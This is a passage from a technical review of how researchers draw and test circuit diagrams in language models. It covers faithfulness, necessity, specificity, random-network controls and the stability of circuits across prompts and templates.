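However, a model can get the same answer without recalling the fact, for example by guessing from a Swedish-sounding name. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) sorted prompts for GPT-2 XL by how the model probably reached its prediction.

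| Basis of the prediction | Clear mid-layer MLP peak at the subject | Largest fall in probability after blocking attention to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Yes | 80% |
| Surface clue, such as a foreign-sounding name | No | Little or none |
| Guess | No | 40% |
| Ordinary text, no fact needed | No | 7% |

For guesses and ordinary text, late MLP blocks at the last position mattered more. When Saynova and colleagues averaged results over a mix of prompts, only a third of which involved exact recall, the peak at the subject still appeared. An averaged diagram can therefore show a step that the model doesn't use for most of the prompts. This may have affected the original finding, which came from 1,209 correct predictions. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of these probably relied on surface clues and that 365 were unlikely to have been memorised.

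Their restoration experiments used the original study's settings, which corrupt the subject with random noise. This noise can exaggerate MLP peaks in GPT-2 XL, so the height of the peak is less reliable than the contrast between the groups.

### Two hops through an intermediate concept

Some feature graphs pass through a concept that the prompt never mentions. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while "capital" features activated "say a capital" features. The two branches met at "say Austin".

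When the researchers inhibited the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, it gave answers that weren't capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is the best evidence for the chain, because Sacramento is the answer that a second step from California to its capital would give.

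Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output. Checking whether one feature changes another can be weaker evidence, because their method fixes the features up to a chosen layer at values that agree with the graph's direct effects. A match among those features is therefore guaranteed.

The chain also has a shortcut from "Dallas" features directly to "Austin" features. Both routes support the same answer, so the two-step path may not have been necessary. Other two-step questions may not produce such a clear graph. Lindsey and colleagues say they chose successful examples, and that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

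### A trunk of MLP blocks

Many component graphs contain a vertical stack of MLP blocks, with attention heads branching off it. The stack can look similar for unrelated tasks, probably because much of its computation is general, such as turning raw tokens into a form that later components can use.

Wang and colleagues' circuit has no such trunk because they studied only attention heads. In a preliminary test, the model could still do the name task when any single MLP block after the first was knocked out, but it failed when all of them were. The model therefore needs these blocks as a group, but the test doesn't show that they do anything specific to names. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar background in feature graphs of arithmetic prompts, where many features only indicated that the text was about numbers or made numbers in general a more likely output.

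Parts of the trunk matter more for some inputs than for others. In Llama 2-7B, Ferrando and Voita found that some MLP blocks had almost no importance for addition and subtraction, and that the last block mattered much less for non-English text. Trunks that look similar may therefore differ in their details, and measuring how much of a trunk is shared requires comparing the circuits for several tasks.

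### The nearly untouched column

In a flow diagram, some token positions have a vertical line that runs through most of the layers with almost nothing joining it. Ferrando and Voita found this pattern when they grouped token positions in Llama 2-7B by which components mattered at each one. In one isolated cluster, 823 of the 826 positions were the first full stop in a text.

Later tokens attend to the full stop much as they attend to the marker that begins every text. In one head in layer 18, attention from tokens after the full stop is split between the full stop and that marker. The same happened with the full stop in "St. Thomas", which doesn't end a sentence, so the pattern doesn't depend on the full stop's grammatical role. The full stop's position therefore seems to work as an attention sink.

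The evidence for this shape, unlike the others, comes from attribution scores and attention maps. Ferrando and Voita mention other research suggesting that an early MLP block causes the shape by writing into a particular set of directions. A direct test would be to remove that update and check whether later tokens still attend to the full stop.

Punctuation and line-break tokens can store information that the model uses later. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features for the candidate rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break before the second line of a couplet. Steering those features changed the line's final word only when the researchers applied it at that position. Comparing a later head's attention map with its contribution map helps to distinguish a token that stores information from an attention sink.

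### What comes from the drawing

Most tools arrange layers along a vertical axis, which makes any graph look like a pipeline. The order only guarantees that a lower component can't read from a higher one. For example, name mover heads 9.9 and 10.0 sit in different rows but do the same job in parallel.

Ferrando and colleagues show how many routes can avoid the full sequence. If a two-layer model has one simplified head per layer, with matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, its output is a sum of four paths:

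$$xW_U + xW_1W_U + xW_2W_U + xW_1W_2W_U$$

A diagram that stacks many rows is poor evidence of a long chain of steps, because a route through a transformer can skip blocks. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP blocks, and a route can go through or around each one, which gives about 16.8 million possible routes. Only one goes through every block, and the average route goes through 12. This count doesn't measure how much each route matters, and MLP blocks don't split neatly into separate paths.

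Pruning explains why these graphs converge on the answer. If a tool starts from the answer and keeps only nodes with a path to it, the graph will converge there even for a model with random weights. Pruning also removes computation the model does for later tokens.

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that their pruned graphs often have nodes in every layer at the last position but only in early layers elsewhere. They suggest that the model often fetches information early and does the rest of its work at the last position. That may be true, but the architecture also accounts for some of the pattern. In GPT-2 small, anything layer 0 writes at an earlier position can reach the last one through any of the 132 heads in layers 1 to 11. What layer 10 writes there can reach it only through the 12 heads in layer 11, and what layer 11 writes there can't affect the prediction.

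How much of the model each node represents also affects the graph's shape. Suppose an attention block and an MLP block each account for 24% of an update, but the tool divides the attention block into 12 heads that contribute equally. Each head then scores 2%, so a threshold of 4% removes all the heads and keeps the MLP block. Over many layers, this alone could create a trunk. Redrawing the graph with whole attention blocks, or with MLP blocks split into neurons, would show how much of the trunk depends on this choice.

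A software error can also make a circuit look simpler than it is. Elhage and colleagues' original diagram of their two-layer model showed a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads. They later found a bug that had hidden other connections. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Which shapes recur across models?

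Induction has the broadest support. *Reading Without a Reader* found a head with an induction score of at least 0.869 in each of eight small models, compared with about 0.011 expected by chance. The highest score, 0.978, was in Pythia-160M, but *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) found no measurable induction circuit in that model. Venkatesh tested how well the model predicted B when A, earlier followed by B, appeared once more in random text. The induction score measures only where a head attends, so the model may have the right attention pattern but be unable to use it in Venkatesh's test.

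Saynova and colleagues reached the same conclusions about fact recall in Llama 2-7B and 13B as in GPT-2 XL. Evidence for the name circuit is less consistent. Ferrando and Voita's flow diagrams for its task looked similar in GPT-2 small and OPT-125m, which have the same number of layers and heads. But Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that directly affected the answer in GPT-2 medium attended to neither name.

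In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) looked for the name circuit's head types in three models with about a billion active parameters. The most important type was different in each model. In Pythia 1B, ablating the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points, while ablating the five strongest candidates for name movers raised it by 7. Suppression heads mattered most in OLMo 1B. Name movers mattered most in OLMoE, where ablating the suppression heads left accuracy almost unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. A head can therefore attend to "Mary" without helping the model say "Mary". Xu's results need replication, partly because GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of Xu's prompts, compared with 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

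Venkatesh found a large difference in how many heads had to be removed, one after another, to cause 80% of the possible damage.

| Task | Pythia 160M / 1.4B / 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B / 1.5B / 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 5 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Induction | None found / 22 / 28 | 2 / 6 / 6 |
| Facts known to every model in the family | 135 / 50 / 93 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

Venkatesh attributes the difference to Qwen2.5's grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training. The counts may not be comparable either, because disabling one set of values in Qwen2.5-1.5B disrupts all six query heads that share it.

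It is also doubtful that the single heads are circuits for these tasks. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts was in layer 0, where damage can disrupt almost anything the model does. Venkatesh's control for the name task was a random head from a middle layer. Ablating other heads in layer 0 and testing the critical head on unrelated text would help show whether that head does something specific or processes the input for every task.

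## Testing whether a diagram describes the model

An analyst who presents a circuit diagram usually makes several claims at once: that the drawn parts can do the task without the rest of the model, that the model relies on them, that the lines matter as well as the nodes, and that the labels are right. A circuit can pass a test of one claim and fail a test of another. This is a reasonable order for the checks:

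| Check | Procedure | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Corrupt everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour remains | Missing parts |
| Necessity | Remove the circuit, then remove a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks | Damage that any removal of that size would cause |
| Edge-level test | Keep only the drawn edges, not every edge of the drawn nodes | Work done by connections the drawing omits |
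| Specificity | Remove other tasks' circuits and measure this task | General machinery mistaken for a task's own mechanism |
| Ordinary text | Look at what each labelled node does across a broad sample of text | Labels that hold only on the task's prompts |
| Random network | Run the same pipeline on a copy of the model with random weights | Results that appear without any learned mechanism |

The prompts for these checks should be new, because the search may have fitted accidents of the prompts it used.

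### Can the circuit do the task alone?

The usual score for sufficiency is faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model. But a useless circuit can score above 0. Wu and Barez found that random circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on two sets of exam-style questions, so a circuit that scores 0.25 there is only slightly better than a random one. Random circuits of the same size therefore give a better baseline than 0.

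The direction of the test also affects the result. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) ran GPT-2 small on corrupted versions of the Mary and John prompts and restored the clean outputs of some heads. Restoring a 13-head circuit recovered 97.2% of the clean behaviour, but restoring just three name mover heads recovered 96.4%, because their clean outputs already contain what the earlier heads computed. This kind of test therefore can't show whether a diagram has the earlier stages right.

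Another problem with restoring clean values is that the clean information can leave the circuit and travel along edges outside it, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out. Running the clean prompt and corrupting everything outside the circuit avoids both problems, because the name movers then depend on the output of the rest of the circuit.

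The number of prompts limits how precise the score can be. If each prompt gives a score between 0 and 1, and the analyst fixes the number of prompts $n$ in advance, the average is within

$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

of the true value with at least 95% confidence. That is ±0.14 for 100 prompts and ±0.03 for 2,000. Asiaee also used a method that gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little, and that stays valid if the analyst watches the results and stops early. With it, 357 samples were enough to establish that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 95% of the behaviour. The three-head circuit needed 840. As Asiaee says, an interval like this makes the score reliable but doesn't show that the score measures the right thing.

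Analysts can also compute the faithfulness score in many ways. Miller and colleagues list six choices: the size of the units, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of the test, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices. Wang and colleagues, for example, described their name circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues conclude that the score partly reflects the researchers' methods, and that seemingly minor changes in ablation can change it a lot.

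The strength of the intervention also affects the faithfulness score. In another of Asiaee's experiments, a compressed image classifier matched the original 99.0% of the time when the test swapped each of its hidden units with probability 0.1, and 68.9% of the time when the probability was 0.5. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the intervention.

### Faithfulness can rank a worse circuit higher

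Geng, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) that choosing the more faithful of two equally large circuits is often a mistake. They ran four discovery methods 30 times each on four tasks, including the names and greater-than tasks in GPT-2 small. They then compared pairs of equally large circuits from the same method, measuring faithfulness by the KL divergence from the full model's output. As a separate measure of quality, they counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts or, for the greater-than task, a valid year.

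The worse circuit ranked higher on faithfulness in 13.2% of pairs for a method that learns which edges to keep, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. Most of these mistakes were small, and the higher-ranked circuit in these pairs was on average one or two percentage points worse.

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing whether a circuit's answer is right with its KL divergence from the full model. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 55% and "John" 45%. A circuit that gives 95% and 5% has the right answer but a KL divergence of 0.69, while one that gives 49% and 51% has the wrong answer but a divergence of only 0.007. However, switching from KL to the logit difference or the difference in probability barely helped. Across the four methods, the error rate was 18.0% with KL, 16.4% with the logit difference and 17.6% with the difference in probability.

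The type of ablation made a larger difference. Geng and colleagues also took the published circuit for each task, swapped some of its parts for others, and compared the altered versions. The table shows how often faithfulness ranked a pair in the wrong order.

| Task | Values from another prompt | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
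| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

When values were replaced with zeros on the greater-than task, choosing by faithfulness was no better than chance, and the wrong choices were worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points. However, the comparison favours using values from another prompt, because the quality measure also used them.

Geng and colleagues think the errors arise because changing everything outside a circuit gives the parts inside it unnatural inputs. One circuit may simply be disrupted less by those inputs than another. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness consistently misranked and restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs.

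The researchers tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, so some corrections could have been luck. When they restored about 5% of the groups of incoming edges, they corrected 72 pairs on the prompts used for the search, and 60 of those corrections also worked on new prompts, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But the restored signals may have given a circuit information that it couldn't have computed itself, so the experiment doesn't yield a better faithfulness score. An analyst with several candidate circuits of similar faithfulness can compare their answers with the full model's on new prompts, and check whether their ranking stays the same under a different type of ablation.

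Matching the model's answers doesn't prove that a circuit works as the model does. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit could reproduce every answer in a different way, and that they found errors in ranking circuits by behaviour.

### Does the model need these parts in particular?

Removing any large set of components will probably damage a model. Li and Subramani correct for this by comparing the circuit with a random control set drawn from the rest of the model:

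$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(\text{control removed}) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{circuit removed})}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{intact model})}$$

Suppose the intact model scores 90%. If it scores 18% with the circuit removed and 72% with the control removed, the necessity is (72 − 18) / 90 = 0.6. If it also scored 18% with the control removed, the necessity would be zero.

The control needs the same mix of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of the components but make up as much as 41% of a circuit. A 20-component circuit could therefore contain eight MLP blocks, while a random set of 20 would usually contain one or none. Without this matching, the circuit might look necessary only because it had more MLP blocks. A good match isn't always possible, though. If a circuit contains 20 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B, only six are left for the control.

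Some circuits pass this kind of test easily. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traced how models represent whether something is alive. In GPT-2, removing the top-20 circuit reduced faithfulness to 0.014, while removing the control sets left it at 0.71 or more. In Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, removing the circuit reduced faithfulness to 0.056 or less, while removing the control sets left it at 0.58 or more.

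If removing a circuit severely damages a model, the damage is weaker evidence for the diagram when there is no control. Wu and Barez found that whichever discovery method had produced the circuit they removed, the rest of the model scored about as badly as a random circuit, even though the circuits themselves clearly differed in quality. A model can stop working without a set of edges even if those edges can't do the task alone.

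Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, found that on the names and greater-than tasks, replacing only the circuit's values with those from a corrupted prompt did more damage than replacing all of the model's values. Unlike a fully corrupted run, a partly corrupted one mixes information from two prompts. The effect disappeared when they replaced the values with zeros instead.

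Necessity scores can also understate a component's importance, because backup heads like those in the name circuit can hide the damage from removing it. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model normally ignores the component.

### Keep only the edges in the drawing

Many studies test a circuit by keeping its nodes and all of their outgoing connections. The tested circuit can be far larger than the one in the diagram. A head in layer 0 of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges: 396 to the queries, keys and values of later heads, 12 to MLP blocks and one to the output. If the diagram shows only one of them, the result of a test that keeps the whole head also depends on the other 408.

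Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, for circuits that copy tokens, keeping all the outgoing edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore seem to explain nearly all of a behaviour when the drawn edges alone explain little of it.

Geng and colleagues faced the same problem with a benchmark of small models that have known mechanisms. The benchmark's software tests nodes, so to reproduce its results with edges they had to keep every outgoing edge of each node. For one model, this increased the circuit from 30 edges to 587. They point out that keeping only the listed edges could have left out contributions that the original test included. A low score on an edge-level test may therefore mean that the analyst has the right nodes but too few edges between them.

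A diagram can also have too many edges. Shi and colleagues tested for this by adding a random path to a circuit, removing one of the new edges, and measuring the effect. An original edge is probably unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than that. They could remove about half the edges of the published greater-than circuit without making it less faithful, and about 20% of the edges of the name circuit with little effect.

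### Would another task's circuit do just as well?

A circuit can be both sufficient and necessary for a task but not specific to it. The first MLP block might be essential for completing "Mary and John" sentences, but it is probably essential for most other tasks too.

Li and Subramani tested for this with six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the names task, a multiple-choice task about colours, and easy and hard science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top 10% of units. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected for at least half of the prompts.

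They measured two properties. *Reuse* is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The *specificity gap* is the drop in a task's accuracy from removing its own circuit, minus the average drop from removing the circuits of the other five tasks. For example, if removing the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 60 points and removing the others lowered it by an average of 59.3, the gap would be 0.7 points.

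| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Component circuits were therefore stable from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as removing the right one. Neuron circuits varied much more between prompts. In the smallest set of neurons that Li and Subramani studied, a single prompt's circuit has about 23,000 neurons, and at 3.9% reuse only about 900 of them belong to the task's circuit. Removing those shared neurons still greatly reduced performance on most tasks, but on the names task it didn't change the model's accuracy at all.

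In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

Component circuits differed more between scoring methods than between tasks. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If each circuit had 20 components, the first pair would share seven or eight and the second pair about 14. Two random circuits of that size would share about two if each contained a tenth of the model's components. Comparing an EAP-IG diagram of addition in one paper with a RelP diagram of the names task in another would therefore reveal little about how the tasks differ.

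Earlier researchers took the large overlap between the circuits for names and for coloured objects as a sign that the model uses the same algorithm for both. Li and Subramani's results weaken that argument, because even the circuits for addition and science questions shared many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads were in all six circuits. One of the heads was an attention sink, which gave the start of the text 7.9 times as much attention as the rest of the prompt.

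Deleting the shared components from a diagram doesn't usually isolate the task's own mechanism either. Li and Subramani compared circuits in pairs and removed only the components exclusive to one of the two. On five of the tasks, this hurt other tasks at least about as much as the intended one. Addition was the exception, since removing its exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. At least one component circuit therefore had a part fairly specific to its task.

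Li and Subramani also consider a more favourable interpretation, that models may generalise well because they apply the same operations to many tasks. If so, the shared components are worth studying for their own sake. This seems plausible, but the diagram would then show operations shared across tasks rather than a mechanism specific to one task. Editing those components to change one behaviour would probably still affect others.

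### What the nodes do on ordinary text

A label that fits an attention head on the task's prompts may not fit it on other text. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to study four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 across a large collection of texts.

The simplest case was a version of induction in which one head in the middle of the model matched rhymes instead of repeated tokens. At the end of "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hadn't appeared before. Feature attributions showed that the head matched the vowel sound and then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads matched words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". The standard induction score misses these heads because it counts only exact repetitions.

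The second head was known to help count the characters since the last line break. On ordinary text, it also attended from "776" to "1" when the model's tokeniser split "1776" into those two pieces, and it connected the pieces of long words such as "interpretability". The three behaviours formed separate clusters when the researchers plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs, which suggests that they are different. The label "line width" would be correct in a diagram of line breaking, but a reader couldn't use it to predict what else would change if someone removed the head.

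Even the description of the year behaviour was slightly wrong. The tokeniser splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, so the researchers expected the head to respond to all of them. When they tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature attributions had shown this limit.

The third head seems to find whatever the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, including the next speaker in a dialogue. It had looked specific to multiple-choice questions, because it attends to the correct option, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues think the head has a single general behaviour, but they couldn't describe it precisely enough to test it on every example.

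The fourth head showed why ordinary text and controlled sentences are both useful. Its attention between places and people made little sense at first. For example, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid. The researchers guessed that the head avoids attending between things that belong together. To test this, they generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others.

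The head's weights support the same explanation. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head turns the country into a query and the cities into keys, the similarity is −0.47, while for cities in other countries it is close to zero.

On ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. This was also the head that attended from "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied Zambia features from a Zambian charity's name to the "a", so the suppression head was responding to a country that didn't fit. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, median attention was 0.27, so the effect wasn't specific to Ivory Coast, though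 it was unusually strong there.

Luger and colleagues conclude that they have found part of what this head does with places. The 98% result is strong evidence for the behaviour on sentences of that form, but weak evidence that the label fits the head in general. A node's label is worth testing first on sentences written for the purpose, then on texts that strongly activate the node, to see how many of them it explains. If it is unclear why a head attends to a particular word, the features at that position may explain it.

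### The same pipeline on a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions, because the neuroscientists had made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

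The proposed control is to run the whole analysis on $B$ random versions of the network and count how many get a result at least as good as the real one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that do as well}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the real network's result, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. For a circuit, that result could be its faithfulness.

The paper demonstrates the control on classifiers that read information from a model's activations. On film reviews, classifiers trained on any layer of BERT detected positive and negative sentiment far better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 random versions of BERT. Random layers still pass on information about the input words, which are often enough to reveal the sentiment. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks.

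The control doesn't always remove the finding. In Pythia-160M, classifiers could estimate a place's location from its name. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. By the last layers, the trained model did significantly better than the version with random layers, so it had learned something about geography beyond what the embeddings contained.

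These experiments don't test circuit diagrams directly, and their control needs some adapting to do so. A random network is no more likely to predict "Mary" than "John", so the usual faithfulness formula would divide by a number close to zero. Using the KL divergence instead avoids this. Randomising just one block can also show whether the result depends on what that block learned. Partly trained versions of the model can serve a similar purpose.

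Outperforming random networks is still an easy test to pass. More fundamentally, the paper argues that a model's behaviour often can't determine which explanation is right. In the earlier example, where either of two units is enough, a circuit with only the first unit reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and so does a circuit with only the second. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help because the two are the same size.

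A different intervention separates the candidate circuits. If both units are 0 and the analyst sets the first one to 1, the model outputs 1. The circuit with only the second unit predicts 0, so it must be incomplete. Setting the second unit to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only the first, leaving the circuit with both. In a real model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. If none of the interventions tried so far separates them, the paper recommends reporting all the circuits that fit.

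The paper argues that many of the improvements in methods so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical corrections. This is its response to the objection that better methods will solve these problems without a new statistical framework. The paper also acknowledges that the framework isn't meant for exploratory work. An analyst who uses a diagram only to decide what to test next doesn't need to run 20 random networks first.

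### Which circuits pass?

Shi and colleagues applied three strict tests to six published circuits. The first requires the circuit and the full model to be about equally likely to score higher on a given prompt. The second requires the model's performance without the circuit to be unrelated to the full model's performance. The third checks whether the circuit contains unnecessary edges.

| Circuit | As good as the model | Nothing relevant left without it | No unnecessary edges |
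|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built into compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, small model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled models show that a correct circuit can pass. But the first test is harsh, because a circuit that scored very slightly below the model on every prompt would fail. Passing the second test means only that the researchers didn't detect a relationship, and they didn't measure how often the test would miss one.

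The same circuits did much better when compared with random circuits. The circuits for names and greater-than were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges. On all four tasks with learned circuits, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set of the same number of edges from outside it. Shi and colleagues conclude that these circuits don't meet the ideal but are far from random parts of the model.

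Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether circuit discovery can detect a real difference between mechanisms. They trained small transformers on a task with two cues. One cue required the model to copy a token from the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer. In six of the trained models, ablations confirmed that copying and recall relied on different groups of components. The circuits discovered in those models for the two cues differed in both edges and behaviour.

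## Whether a second analysis draws the same circuit

Two analysts who study the same behaviour in the same model can draw different circuit diagrams if they sample different prompts, phrase them differently or choose different software settings. This matters most to a reader who wants to act on a diagram, for example by removing a head or telling a regulator which layers produce a behaviour.

### How a small change in scores changes the drawing

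An edge that scores near the threshold can appear in one drawing but not in another. Suppose two analysts score the same five edges on different samples of prompts and keep the edges that score at least 0.30.

| Edge | Score on sample 1 | In the drawing? | Score on sample 2 | In the drawing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | Yes | 0.88 | Yes |
| B | 0.60 | Yes | 0.62 | Yes |
| C | 0.31 | Yes | 0.29 | No |
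| D | 0.29 | No | 0.31 | Yes |
| E | 0.10 | No | 0.11 | No |

No score differs by more than 0.02, but one drawing contains edges A, B and C, and the other contains A, B and D. They share two of four edges, a Jaccard overlap of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.50 or 0.20, the drawings would be identical because no score is close to either value. A real model has thousands of edges, and many of their scores usually lie near any threshold.

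If two circuits of equal size have a Jaccard overlap of $J$, each shares $2J/(1+J)$ of its edges with the other, so an overlap of 0.5 means that they share two thirds. If the circuits differ in size, the overlap can't exceed the smaller size divided by the larger, even when one circuit contains the other.

Comparing how the two analyses rank all the edges avoids the threshold. In the example, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.9. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compared rankings for addition in Gemma-2-2B across 64 subtasks that differed in how many digits each number had. But Sun still needed a correlation cut-off to decide which subtasks used the same circuit. At 0.4 all 64 formed one family, at 0.6 there were about five families, and close to 1 every subtask had its own. The five families seem meaningful because they separated sums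 with a longer first number from sums with a longer second number, and the model's accuracy on such mirrored subtasks sometimes differed by more than 20%.

### New prompts from the same task

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced part of the instability to variation in edge scores between prompts. When they measured edge effects in GPT-2 small by exact patching, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. For EAP's gradient-based estimates, it often exceeded the average. If the standard deviation equals the average, a mean over 100 prompts still has a standard error of 10%. For an edge that scores 0.30, that is 0.03, which is enough to swap C and D in the example.

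They then ran EAP-IG on 100 datasets for each task, drawing each dataset's prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between circuits was 0.56. It was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, although the paraphrasing test left out one task. Two one-billion-parameter Llama models gave less stable circuits than GPT-2 small.

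Many of these circuits reproduced the full model's answers poorly, though. Those from the resampled datasets differed from the model's answer on 44% of prompts on average, so the experiment may overstate how much good circuits vary. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a circuit-discovery toolkit, reports average overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 between circuits found with three random seeds, in twelve combinations of model and task.

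A better estimate of each edge's effect can remove some of the noise. EAP-IG multiplies its average gradient by the total change in the activation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) presents conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change in that step, then adds the results. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 0.9 in one step and from 0.9 to 1 in the next, and the output rises by the same amount as the activation until 0.9, then stays constant. The gradients at the start of the steps are 1 and 0. EAP-IG's formula gives (1 + 0)/2 × 1 = 0.5, while CEAP gives 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, which is the true change in the output.

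Wu and colleagues compared CEAP and EAP-IG on samples of 1,000 prompts in four GPT-2 and Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful.

Whether the remaining variation matters depends on what the circuit is for. *CircuitSteer* (2026) traced feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B on two samples of prompts and used each circuit to build vectors that steer the model's behaviour. The two circuits' edges overlapped by 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy, but the steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. Each vector averages the directions of many features, so swapping a few features changes it little. The variation matters more to someone who wants to explain what a particular edge does, because that edge may be missing from the second circuit.

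### New wording for the same task

Wu and colleagues also traced circuits for single prompts written from different templates. One of their tasks was subject-verb agreement, where "The book on the table" takes a singular verb and "The books on the table" a plural one. In GPT-2 small, the templates for this task fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. Training a model to have sparse connections tends to make its circuits more compact, but the researchers found no strong evidence that it makes the model use one circuit for every template. Because nobody can test every possible template, they doubt that a complete circuit for a task can be found.

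Low overlap doesn't show that a circuit fails on another template. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether circuits transfer between variants of a task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. They traced a circuit for each variant with EAP-IG, keeping 5% of the model's edges, and measured how faithful it was on the others. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise.

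| Task | Both directions work | Only one works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Matching objects to boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Whether a circuit transfers depends heavily on the task. The circuits for repeated sequences always transferred. In the box task, the model reads sentences such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and names the object in one of the boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit traced on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

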